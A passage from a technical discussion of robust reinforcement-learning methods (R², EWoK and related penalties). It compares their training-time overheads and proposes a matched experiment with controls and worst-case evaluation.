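Wang and colleagues' Double DQN run on Cartpole has 50,000 steps and about 24,500 network updates. If R² added 0.58 ms to each update, as it did on Derman and colleagues' machine, the whole run would take about 14 seconds longer. EWoK added about a minute to a four-minute run. The two groups used different graphics cards and implementations, so this rough comparison doesn't prove that R² adds less time than EWoK, but it shows that a method with a larger relative slowdown can add less time overall.

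The time EWoK adds to training depends mainly on how fast the simulator runs. In the walker runs with SAC, the nine million extra simulator calls added an hour, or about 0.4 ms per call, including the time to evaluate the candidates. If each call took 10 ms, as it might in a detailed simulation of fluids or soft materials, the extra calls would take 25 hours. A penalty that needs only one next state would add no simulation time.

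The methods also provide different amounts of robustness, and none of these timings measures how long a method takes to reach a given level. A method that takes twice as long and copes with twice the disturbance may be preferable to a fast one that barely changes the policy. The timings also exclude the runs used to choose κ, N or α, which can easily outweigh a 20% difference in training time.

### A matched test

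A fair test would keep the learner, network, tasks and seeds the same and change only how robustness enters. SAC on the walker tasks would be a good choice, because EWoK has already run there. The simulator would draw the same number of candidate next states for every method, and the program would weight them in proportion to exp(−v/κ), choosing κ each time to keep the KL divergence from equal weights at a fixed budget. Three versions of the learner could then use those weights:

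1. The kernel-estimation version picks one candidate according to the weights, uses its value in the target and continues from it.
2. The regularised version uses the weighted average of all the candidates' values in the target and continues from a candidate picked with equal probability.
3. The mixed version uses the weighted average in the target but continues from a candidate picked according to the weights.

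With κ = 5 and the draws A, A, B, A and C from the three-state example, the kernel-estimation, regularised and mixed versions all have the same expected next-state value, 3.33. The kernel-estimation and mixed versions visit states in the same way, so any difference between them would come from the extra randomness in the target. The regularised and mixed versions have the same target, so comparing them would show whether practising in the bad states helps. The main practical argument for EWoK is that it does, but no experiment described here isolates this effect.

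The test should also include penalties that need only one next state, such as R² or the spread, because avoiding repeated draws is one of their main attractions. Setting their radii equal to the KL budget would be meaningless, given the warning by Huang and colleagues about comparing radii. It would be better to tune every method until it loses the same share of its return in the unchanged environment, say 5%, and then compare returns under disturbances not used in the tuning.

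The test also needs controls. An ordinary learner with a constant subtracted from every reward would show how much of a penalty's benefit is unrelated to an uncertainty set. Another ordinary learner should get as many simulator calls as EWoK, which means ten times as many training steps if EWoK uses 10 draws. Making each task deterministic would help check the code, because the three versions above should then behave like ordinary SAC.

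The lowest return over each test range and the worst tenth of the runs matter more than the interquartile mean. The 30 seeds that Zhou and colleagues used would be a reasonable minimum. Researchers should also use an optimiser to search for the most damaging combination of parameters, since changing one at a time can miss it. They should record simulator calls, network updates and total time separately on one machine, so that someone with a slower simulator can work out which method would take them less time.
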